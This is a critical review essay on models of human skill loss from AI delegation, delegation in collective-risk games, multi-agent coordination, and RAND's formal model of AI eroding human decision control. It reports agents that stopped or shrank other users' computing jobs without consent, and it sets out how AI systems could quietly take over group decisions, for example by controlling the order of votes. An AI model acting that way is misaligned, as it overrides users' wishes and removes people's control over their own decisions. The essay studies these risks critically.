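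Suppose someone with a capability of 0.8 delegates a tenth of their work to an AI with a capability of 0.85. With the paper's usual settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, and γ and δ both 0.5), they gain 0.007 in capability from learning in one time step and lose 0.002 from forgetting, so they are still improving. But the share of work they delegate is growing by almost 7 percent a step, and once it passes about a fifth, they lose more from forgetting than they gain from learning.

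### The tipping point

The system has two stable states, one in which people have full capability and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no capability and delegate everything. Between them lies a *saddle*, an unstable balance point where learning exactly offsets forgetting, and people's advantage over the AI exactly offsets the social pressure to use it. A small push away from the saddle leads to either full capability or collapse, depending on its direction.

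With the usual settings, the balance point moves as follows:

| AI capability (K) | Capability at the balance point | Delegation at the balance point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Better AI moves the balance point closer to full capability and no delegation, so a smaller lapse can start a collapse. The person in the example returns to full capability if K is 0.7 but loses the skill if K is 0.85. At K = 1 the safe state stops being stable, and everyone ends up dependent.

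Park and colleagues call the collapse practically irreversible, but solving their equation shows that someone with no skill would regain a capability of 0.5 about 92 time steps after losing access to the AI. The paper's own sensitivity analysis gives 78. Its estimate of about 2,000 steps is a mistake, because recovery would take 1,000 steps even if learning stayed as slow as it is at the very beginning, and learning speeds up as capability returns. Losing the skill takes about as long as regaining it, since at full delegation capability falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in 92 steps. The paper's warning that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo therefore doesn't follow from its equations.

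The equations do support a weaker kind of lock-in. While the AI is available, a person without the skill has no incentive to stop delegating, so recovering the skill requires someone to remove the AI or restrict its use. How hard that would be depends on competition, which the model leaves out.

### A hundred simulated workers

Park and colleagues also built an agent-based version with 100 people and 200 time steps. At each step, each person delegates with probability D and otherwise practises. Capability and delegation also vary a little at random. People start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. In 5 percent of steps the AI fails and everyone has to work without it.

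| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The threshold, defined as the point where this curve is steepest, is about 0.85. Changing the settings one at a time moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

The starting point matters more. When people start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate only 2 percent of their work, the paper reports no collapse at any K below 1 in the equation version. The 0.85 figure therefore depends on the starting point as well as the AI, and applies to people who start out moderately skilled and already delegate a tenth of their work. Park and colleagues attribute collapses below K = 1 to random variation that carries people over the tipping point, but with the paper's usual starting values, the equations produce a collapse at K = 0.85 without any randomness.

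The exact figures are also hard to reproduce from the paper. The simulations use a setting called *scope*, the share of tasks the AI can do, which appears in neither equation. A run in the supplement, with K at 0.9 and the same 5 percent failure rate, ends with a capability near 0.35 instead of 0.16, though the direction of the effect is the same in both.

### Unreliable AI and practice days

In the simulation, people keep more of their skill if the AI often fails. At K = 0.9, final capability was 0.127 with perfectly reliable AI, 0.278 when it failed in 20 percent of steps, and 0.346 when it failed in 25 percent. Each failure forces everyone to practise. The model leaves out the harm the failures cause, such as harm to the patients of a doctor who has to work alone after losing the skill.

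Compulsory practice has a similar effect without the surprise:

| Share of work done without AI | Final capability at K = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

A 20 percent requirement, or one day a week, preserves 92 percent more capability than no requirement, as Park and colleagues emphasize, but people still lose more than 60 percent of the capability they started with. The paper's introduction says such a policy preserves the majority of human capability, but in these runs that takes a 30 percent requirement.

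The collapse might be hard to notice from the work. Suppose the quality of each task equals the capability of whoever does it. At the start, with K at 0.9, average quality is 0.81. It rises to about 0.9 after people have lost most of their skill and delegated nearly everything. A manager who measured only the work would see an improvement, and human skill would be the unmeasured attribute. Whether anyone is worse off depends on what people still need the skill for, which the model doesn't represent.

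### Four rates from four observations

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β in four fields:

| Field | Observation | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% lower after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% lower after 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | About 30% lower after 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% lower after 240 months | 0.002 per month |

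Each rate is calculated from a single observation as β = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time. A rate of 0.02 a week for 12 weeks gives a decline of 21 percent because the rate was calculated from that decline. Any decline over any period would produce a rate that fits perfectly. The formula also omits learning and the entire delegation equation, so these data can't show whether a tipping point exists.

Park and colleagues partly concede this. They write that fitting one number to one observation leaves "zero degrees of freedom", and that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. They still see value in using one model structure for four fields, but when delegation is constant, that structure reduces to ordinary exponential decay. A plain exponential curve would therefore fit the one observation from each field just as well.

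Some of the observations don't measure forgetting. The school figure comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48 percent better in practice sessions, then scored 17 percent below a group without AI on a closed-book exam. The group without AI could have learned more from practice, without anyone forgetting anything. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that this experiment and similar ones don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

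*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an even quicker effect in a randomized experiment with 354 people. Some had an AI assistant for 15 fraction problems, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, on which the people who had used AI did worse. The change was so fast that missed practice and a reduced willingness to persist are more plausible explanations than decay of an old skill.

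The paper bases its navigation rate on a correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and changes in spatial memory over three years. A correlation measures how closely two things are related, but not how much memory changed, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrived at 30 percent.

For flying, 38 percent of airline pilots failed certain awareness tasks in a simulator, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38 percent loss of capability. But the share of pilots who fail can be very different from the amount of skill each has lost. If every pilot slipped just below the pass mark, all of them would fail although each had lost very little. The figure comes from *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), which set out to study what pilots think about while automation is flying and wasn't designed to measure decline over a career.

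Evidence from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a simulator study by Casner, Geven and colleagues, is more mixed. Pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even in pilots who rarely practised them, but pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map. Park and colleagues think this fits their model because pilots delegate the mental tasks more completely. But some skills may last longer than others, however much pilots delegate them.

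### Checking the colonoscopy rate

Colonoscopy offers the best test of a fitted rate because other researchers have since measured the same skill. The original data come from four Polish centers where doctors began using AI that highlights possible polyps. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the centers introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

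The study involved 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Applying the same formula to the ends of this interval gives weekly forgetting rates of about 0.005 to 0.04.

The drop may also have other causes. Patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, such as the proportion of women, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the number of adenomas found per examination, which showed no statistically significant fall. That objection is weak, because the number fell by about 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to confirm the fall. But the number of *advanced* adenomas per examination stayed the same. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical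 reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. A loss like the Polish one would have brought them down to about 22 percent, just outside the range the trial's confidence interval allows. The less experienced doctors didn't get worse either.

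The question remains open, partly because the experienced doctors may have delegated very little to AI, which hadn't improved their results while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. The equations allow quick recovery from a small loss. Neither study tests recovery from a collapse, since none of these doctors came close to losing the skill.

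A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. According to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. If skill decayed at 0.02 a week, doctors would have lost 96 percent of their ability over that time. They may have been learning as well as forgetting, but if so, the single-observation formula can't predict what happens over several years, because it leaves out learning.

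### What the school scores can show

The paper's largest data set comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The average mathematics score across the OECD fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using each country's internet adoption as the delegation rate. They used the same fitted values of α, β and the factor that converts capability into PISA points for every country. The fit accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.946).

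Most of that variation is probably between countries rather than over time. In 2025, the gap in mathematics between the highest- and lowest-scoring OECD countries was 145 points, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. That gap is about five times the fall in the OECD average over 19 years. A forecast that repeated each country's first score every year would probably also have a high R².

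The model must use those first scores. In its equation, less delegation means more capability, so if every country started with the same score, Indonesia, where 2 percent of people were online in 2003, would end up ahead of Sweden. In reality it is far behind. The methods section has no explanation of how the scores enter the model, but the obvious way is to start each country's curve at its own first score.

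That would undermine the paper's main statistical argument. Park and colleagues prefer their model because it has the lowest BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes each extra parameter. Its BIC is 521, compared with 547 for exponential decay and 541 for a separate straight line for each country. But they count 16 parameters for the exponential model, 15 of which are the countries' starting levels, and only three for their own. With 102 data points, each parameter adds about 4.6 to the BIC, so counting 15 starting levels for their model too would raise its BIC to about 590, the worst of the three.

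Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation. An adoption rate of 97 percent in Sweden doesn't mean that Swedish pupils delegate 97 percent of their mathematics. Almost all the scores are also from before chatbots were widely available. Park and colleagues accept that they can't establish a cause, but argue that any rival explanation would have to track internet adoption across 15 countries on three continents. Internet adoption tracks national wealth, though, so anything that affected rich countries differently from poorer ones might meet that requirement.

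The fit takes delegation from data, so it uses neither the delegation equation nor K. Even a perfect fit would provide no evidence about whether capability collapses when K passes 0.85.

The 2025 results provide another check on the forgetting rate, β. The average mathematics score fell by another 9 points to 463. The fitted β is 0.004, presumably per year, given the size of the declines. At that rate, pupils who delegated everything and learned nothing would lose only about 6 points in three years. From 2018 to 2022, they would have lost about 8 points, but the average fell by 17. Something other than this forgetting must have caused much of these declines, and the pandemic is an obvious candidate for the earlier one.

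Average science scores stayed the same between 2022 and 2025, while reading scores fell by 14 points. The same pupils with the same internet access took all three tests, so the model would need a separate delegation rate for each subject. Better measures are becoming available. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 percent of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. According to an OECD statement (2026), students who said they didn't use AI to draft writing assignments did better than those who said they did, though this may be because weaker students are more likely to ask for help.

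Park and colleagues also count one of the model's failed predictions as support for it. They note that PISA scores fell less than their model predicts and call this a "validating prediction", on the grounds that calculator-like tools are safe. They would presumably have counted a larger fall as support too.

### When a collapse should become visible

To find out whether AI has passed the threshold, Park and colleagues divide its scores on four tests by those of human experts. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A more skeptical estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its average to 0.83. GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025.

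Other tests give very different results. Jolakoski and colleagues scored a frontier model on abilities such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory, and it reached only 54 percent of their human baseline. Exam results can't show how much of a job people would hand over, so the estimated date of the crossing depends largely on which test is used.

Suppose that the threshold was nevertheless passed in March 2023, and that people have since relied on AI as heavily as the people in the original studies relied on their tools. By December 2026, 45 months later, the fitted rates imply the following:

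| Field | Time to lose half the skill | Skill left after 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (one session a week) | 15 weeks | Under 1% |
| Colonoscopy | 35 weeks | 2% |
| Navigation | 5.8 years | 64% |
| Flying | 29 years | 91% |

At the two fastest rates, heavy users should already be almost helpless without AI. The colonoscopy studies show nothing close to this, although they involve a specialized tool that has little in common with GPT-4. At the slowest rate, users would keep at least half their skill until 2052, and ordinary variation in their performance could hide the loss for years.

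The simulation doesn't narrow this down, because its time steps have no fixed length. Its 200 steps last about six years if the forgetting rate of 0.03 per step represents the colonoscopy rate, and 250 years if it represents the flying rate.

One could therefore explain away a missing collapse by saying that forgetting is slow in that field, that AI covers too few of the tasks, or that it fails often enough to keep people in practice. Park and colleagues already explain the harmlessness of calculators this way, by giving them a scope of 0.01, compared with 0.8 for the AI of 2030. They describe such figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. To make the threshold refutable, someone would have to measure forgetting, scope and delegation in one occupation first, and then predict what better AI will do to unaided skill there.

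Such a study could test two distinctive predictions of the model. As AI improves, unaided skill should drop suddenly near the threshold instead of declining smoothly. And people who have lost most of a skill should at first recover much more slowly than people who have lost a little. A smooth decline or a quick rebound from near zero would count against the model, as would stable skill among people who have handed over nearly all of a task for much longer than the fitted rate allows.

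*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a suitable study design for a related question. Teams would receive an AI checking tool in random order until all of them had it, and researchers would test people's unaided performance during the rollout. Comparing teams that had the tool for different lengths of time would separate lost skill from changes that affect everyone. A second randomized group could receive extra training to test whether replacing the missing practice prevents the decline. By the paper's own account, if people keep their skill despite less practice, the assumed loss may be weak for that task.

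### Can AI raise human ability?

In Park and colleagues' main model, better AI can only harm capability, because its only effect on people is to make delegation more tempting. They also consider a version with two skills, where people can use the time they save to get better at something else. If AI takes over one skill and people spend all the freed time on the other, total capability ends up slightly above its starting level. If AI is good at both, both skills collapse. The benefit therefore lasts only while there is some valuable skill that AI can't take over.

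Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the idea that AI learns from what people write. Their model links human ability, the quality of shared data and AI capability. Human ability follows

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

where u is the share of thinking that people offload to AI and r is the contribution of education. AI capability doesn't appear, so a brilliant tutor and a useless chatbot have the same effect on their users. If a and b are both 1 and r is 0, ability settles at 4 when people offload a fifth of their thinking, 1 when they offload half, and 0.25 when they offload four fifths. People and AI can improve together in this model, but only because people do most of their own thinking.

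The equations in Wu and colleagues' model don't produce the critical level of offloading that the paper reports, at which the system abruptly changes from improvement to decline. For any fixed u above zero, the equations are linear and have a single stable resting state, which shifts smoothly as u changes. The threshold in the simulation is the point where a smooth curve changes most. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and don't fit it to data.

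Jolakoski and colleagues do allow AI to raise human ability. They separate reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge, and each helps the other grow. AI can strengthen or weaken these links, and can make either ability fade faster or more slowly. Suppose it makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities fall. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times the harm, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. If it is more than 1.89 times the harm, the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough that both rise.

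| Harm to reasoning | Help with building knowledge | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

The changes are in points on a scale like that of an IQ test. The model also allows a collapse. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears once AI is capable enough.

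Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strengths of AI's effects instead of estimating them, and they know of no study that has followed people's abilities through years of heavy AI use. The Turkish school experiment at least suggests that the effect on skill depends on the kind of help the AI gives. A third group of students used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but not full answers. They improved even more in practice than the students with unrestricted access, and on the later exam they did not score significantly below students who had practiced without AI.

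## Simulated groups that act through AI agents

When everyone in a group acts through an AI agent, delegation can change how well the group works together, as well as what each person can do alone. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review some experiments where delegation made people more cooperative and others where it made them more dishonest. Much of their evidence for greater cooperation comes from a game in which players try to avoid a shared loss.

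### The collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose everything. The game represents problems such as climate change, where people have to give something up to avoid a larger loss.

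If everyone pays 2 units a round, the pot reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player ends up with 4 on average. Each player is tempted to let others pay, because a player who pays nothing while the other five cover the cost keeps all 40.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), some participants handed the whole game to an agent. These agents were simple rules, not modern AI systems. Three of the five available agents contributed a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4). A "compensator" contributed only if the other players had put in 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent only if they had put in 10 or more. Other participants programmed their own agent by choosing five settings. Nobody could change an agent once the game had started.

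| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six agents chosen from the list | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents programmed by participants | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The likely explanation is that an agent commits people to a plan. Someone who plays directly may plan to pay 2 units a round, then stop in anger after seeing another player pay nothing, whereas an agent carries on. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also discuss earlier bargaining experiments in which people behaved just as fairly when they only stated in advance what they would do in each situation. This suggests that the benefit comes from deciding in advance, and that the agent only holds people to their decision.

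Han and colleagues describe the gain in group success as significant, but it could easily be due to chance. Of the groups that delegated, 20 of 23 succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favor about one time in six. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. The pandemic prevented further sessions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021).

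Delegation also had drawbacks. Payoffs varied more between participants, and most of those who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 percent of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

### Mistakes before the game and during it

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary model to test whether delegation still helps when people make mistakes. In a simulated population of 100, players use one of five strategies, similar to the five agents in the experiment, and copy strategies that earn more. People who play directly may make a mistake in any round. People who delegate may pick the wrong agent or enter a wrong setting, but the agent then follows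 its instructions perfectly.

Without mistakes, all three ways of playing gave the same result. Groups that chose ready-made agents reached the target more often than direct players when the probability of a mistake was above zero but below about 45 percent. People who programmed their own agents lost this advantage at about 16 percent. Direct play did badly at low error rates because even occasional mistakes allowed players who never contribute to spread quickly through the population.

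Part of this advantage comes from how the model counts mistakes. Suppose each decision has a 5 percent chance of being a mistake. A direct player makes ten decisions and has a 40 percent chance of making at least one mistake. Someone who fills in four settings has a 19 percent chance, and someone who picks an agent from a list has a 5 percent chance. Picking the wrong agent may also do no harm, because three of the five strategies behave identically in a group where everyone starts by paying 2.

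Terrucha and colleagues use the same probability for every kind of mistake because no experiment has measured the actual probabilities. If choosing the right agent is much harder than playing a round correctly, delegation could lose its advantage. The model also assumes that everyone in a population nearly always shares one strategy, so its success rates come from groups whose members all intend to play the same way, while real groups usually include people with different strategies.

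In another evolutionary simulation, the effect of AI agents on cooperation depended on the rule they followed. Hintze (2024) studied a public goods game, in which contributions to a common pot grow before the players share them. Cooperation needed less growth to spread when the agents copied the players. Agents that always cooperated didn't lower the growth needed, because they gave players no extra reason to cooperate. Letting players control how often their agents cooperated didn't lower it either.

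### A larger experiment with a less favorable result

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, later ran a bigger one online with 460 people in 115 groups of four (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025). It had a target of 80 and a 50 percent risk of losing everything. Some players could pay 0, 2 or 4 each round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4.

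In the first game, 42 of the 71 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly. With three possible payments, the difference in success was not statistically significant. With five possible payments, groups that played directly succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for delegating groups.

With three possible payments, the delegating groups' pots averaged 92 in the first game, well above the target and more than the direct players paid in. But the totals varied widely, so some groups paid more than they needed to while others fell just short. A person who sees in the last round that the pot is 3 units short can pay the difference. These agents could respond to what others paid and switch strategy once, but only in ways their owners had planned before the game.

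At a 50 percent risk, a near miss is also the worst result. Players who pay 20 and reach the target keep 20. Players who pay nothing also keep 20 on average, because they have an even chance of keeping 40. Players who pay 20 and narrowly miss the target keep 10 on average.

Commitment therefore stops people from giving up in anger, but it also stops them from correcting a small error in time. After a surprise announcement, the same groups played a second game, for which owners could reprogram their agents. Among groups that had failed, delegators raised their contributions considerably, while direct players tended to fail again. Han and colleagues emphasize this persistence in their review but don't mention that, with five possible payments, delegating groups were still significantly less successful in the second game.

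Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment favored delegation because it had larger groups, fewer payment options for players and higher risk. They changed each of these at least some of the time, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

In a more realistic set of simulations, separate agents did worse than a single shared one. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested language-model agents in four settings where users compete for something scarce:

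- researchers share an overnight computing budget
- programmers share a queue for adding code before a release
- patients share a fully booked clinic calendar
- friends or travelers share a food order or a booking

In each case, either a single "coordinator" agent served all the users or each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the patient who had to move.

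| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

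An agent that serves one user resembles an optimizer with a subset proxy, because other users' wishes don't count towards its goal. But most of the failures don't look like overoptimization. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the fourth setting, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet received it when it committed the group. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' computing jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, although the runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

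The results probably differ mainly because the studies use different comparisons. The collective-risk experiments compare separate agents with separate people, while Paliskara and colleagues compare separate agents with one agent that knows everyone's wishes and can act for all of them. In the collective-risk game, such a coordinator could contribute 2 units for each player in every round and always reach the target. By that standard, the separate agents' 87 percent success rate would also look like a failure. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test people acting for themselves, so separate agents might still do better than people would in these settings.

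The tasks also differ. In the collective-risk game, everyone knows the target and the fair share, and an agent following a fixed rule keeps contributing without having to decide whether to act. In the computing setting, agents have to find out whose jobs matter most, and someone has to make the others wait.

Better rules closed much of the gap with the coordinator. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients that day, to use information that arrived through other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised success with Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, while the coordinator reached 84.3 percent without them. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator. In the fourth setting, blocking an order until the agent had read its messages helped,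 but adding a lead agent hardly did. Paliskara and colleagues caution that where different people's agents happen to meet, there may be nobody to appoint a lead or set such rules.

Agents built on the same model can also fail because they respond alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares agents with people, which *Worse Together* does not. A shared message about traffic led the agents to crowd together, while people spread out more evenly. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average journey of under 60 minutes, and no agent did. With a different message, groups of agents stayed nearly balanced, so similarity does not always cause crowding.

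In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete eight jobs if at least six chose one service and at least two chose the other. Identical agents have no obvious way to decide which of them should choose which service. Giving each agent a different random number, rather than the same one, helped them split between the services. Both rules leave the agents' goals and abilities unchanged, so the difference in the group's result comes from the set-up.

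### A thousand users who lose skill by assumption

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulate 1,000 people using NetLogo, a program for building agent-based models. Each person has six skills, scored from 0 to 1, and faces a stream of random tasks. The main rules are:

- A task done alone closes up to 5 percent of the gap between a skill and full mastery.
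- A task done with AI closes only about 0.1 percent of the gap at most.
- Repeated use of AI wears skills away at a rate the modeller chooses.
- Work done with AI is as good as the AI, however skilled the person is.

Like Park and colleagues in their equations, Di Santi and Florida assume skill loss, and they say so explicitly. They aim to test a set of measures, not to estimate how quickly real people lose skills.

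One measure, the amplification index, compares the combined work of people and AI with the better of the two working alone. A positive score means that the combination is better than either. Another, the drift rate, tracks how people's unaided performance changes over time. With moderate skill loss, the averages over 20 runs were:

| Use of AI | Amplification index | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 0 | −0.0004 |
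| Mixed | −0.028 | 0.0001 |
| Minimal | −0.265 | 0.0001 |

The index was never positive. Removing skill loss raised the mixed score only to −0.021, and none of 2,640 further combinations of settings produced a positive score. The last rule guarantees this. If AI work scores 0.8 and unaided work scores 0.6, every task gets one of those two scores, so the average can't exceed 0.8, whatever the other settings are. Di Santi and Florida recognize that the limit is built into the model's structure. They put it at about −0.068, but this conflicts with their own scores of −0.0055 for mixed use with other settings and 0 for full delegation.

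They then add a bonus for combining human and AI ability:

quality of assisted work = A + α × H × A

A is the AI's quality, H is the person's unaided performance, and α sets the size of the bonus. The index was now positive in 556 of 1,215 runs. This shows that the index can detect a benefit when the model contains one, but it doesn't show that real people and AI systems combine in this way. The index stayed at or below zero when the AI's quality was 0.9. Di Santi and Florida attribute this to the higher standard the combination has to beat. The formula alone doesn't explain this result, because someone who uses AI for everything gains α × H in relative terms, whatever the AI's quality.

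The drift rate is the more worrying result. It was indistinguishable from zero for people who delegated everything, even though they ended up with very little skill. This is probably because the reported figures come from the end of each run, when there was little skill left to lose. A company that first tested its staff without AI after years of heavy use could similarly overlook the skills they had lost. It would need a measurement from before staff began using AI.

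The simulated people also never interact under the rules Di Santi and Florida describe. The model is in effect one user repeated 1,000 times, so it can't show whether delegation helps or harms a group.

### Four types of agent and no people

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) uses NetLogo to simulate interacting agents. Cooperators support the group, defectors pursue their own gain, "super-reciprocators" amplify cooperation, and free riders exploit others' efforts. The simulation ran for 157,097 iterations and tracked 12 measures. Cooperation lasted only when resources were plentiful (a setting of at least 6). Sparse populations tended to reach agreement, while dense ones broke into competing groups.

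These results concern how cooperation depends on resources and crowding. In a post about the research, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Monasterio Astobiza draws the much broader conclusion that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at alignment and optimization.

The simulation can't support the conclusion that AI agents threaten human agency. None of its four types represents a human, so it contains no human decisions that an AI system could take over. The conclusion depends on the label "AI agents", because every number would be the same if the modeller had called the four types fishing crews.

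The word "alignment" is also confusing, because here it means how similarly the simulated agents behave, not whether they do what people want. Alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions, which Monasterio Astobiza calls partial consensus. The post still compares the agents to over-optimized systems that become uniform and predictable. Because alignment barely changed, the results are weak evidence that more of it leaves less room for anything else.

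The post connects the simulation to society by analogy, mainly to hiring software that filters job applicants by fixed criteria and leaves recruiters less room for judgment. That may well happen, but evidence for it has to come from studies of hiring. The paper's abstract is more careful than the post and warns against mistaking complex patterns produced by simple rules for real intelligence. To test the conclusion about human agency, the model would need to include people who make some decisions, AI systems that can take over those decisions, and a way for people to take them back.

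## Models that measure who decides

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model how groups of people can lose control of their decisions to AI systems. They analyze which combinations of a group's members can settle a decision. A second model covers one person who takes advice from an AI system. Both models measure control, which people may want for its own sake or because they need it to fix other problems.

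### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is any set of members. It is *decisive* if the group always chooses one option over another when everyone in the coalition prefers it, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

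In a five-member committee that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to pick three members from five. The counts change as follows when AI systems replace human members:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
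| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When two of the five members are AI systems, people still hold 60 percent of the seats, but they can pass a proposal without AI support only if all three agree. Three AI members can pass proposals without any human support.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. In the table, every minimal coalition has three members, so only the composition changes. Other changes affect the size, so one metric isn't enough.

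### Three ways to lose control

The first of Moon and Boudreaux's three pathways is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part. If two of the five human members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can settle a vote. Every coalition is still all human, but the smallest one that can settle a vote now has two members instead of three.

In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. If two AI systems join the original five people, a majority is four out of seven. Of the 35 minimal coalitions, only five are all human.

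In *agenda control*, the AI system has no vote but shapes which options people see. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls this the subtlest pathway because people wouldn't know about the options the system had left out.

An AI system that sets the agenda may not even need to hide anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters and three options. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option. If people vote for what they prefer each time, the order of the votes decides everything:

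| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

An AI system that schedules the votes can therefore produce any of the three results, although only people vote and they see every option.

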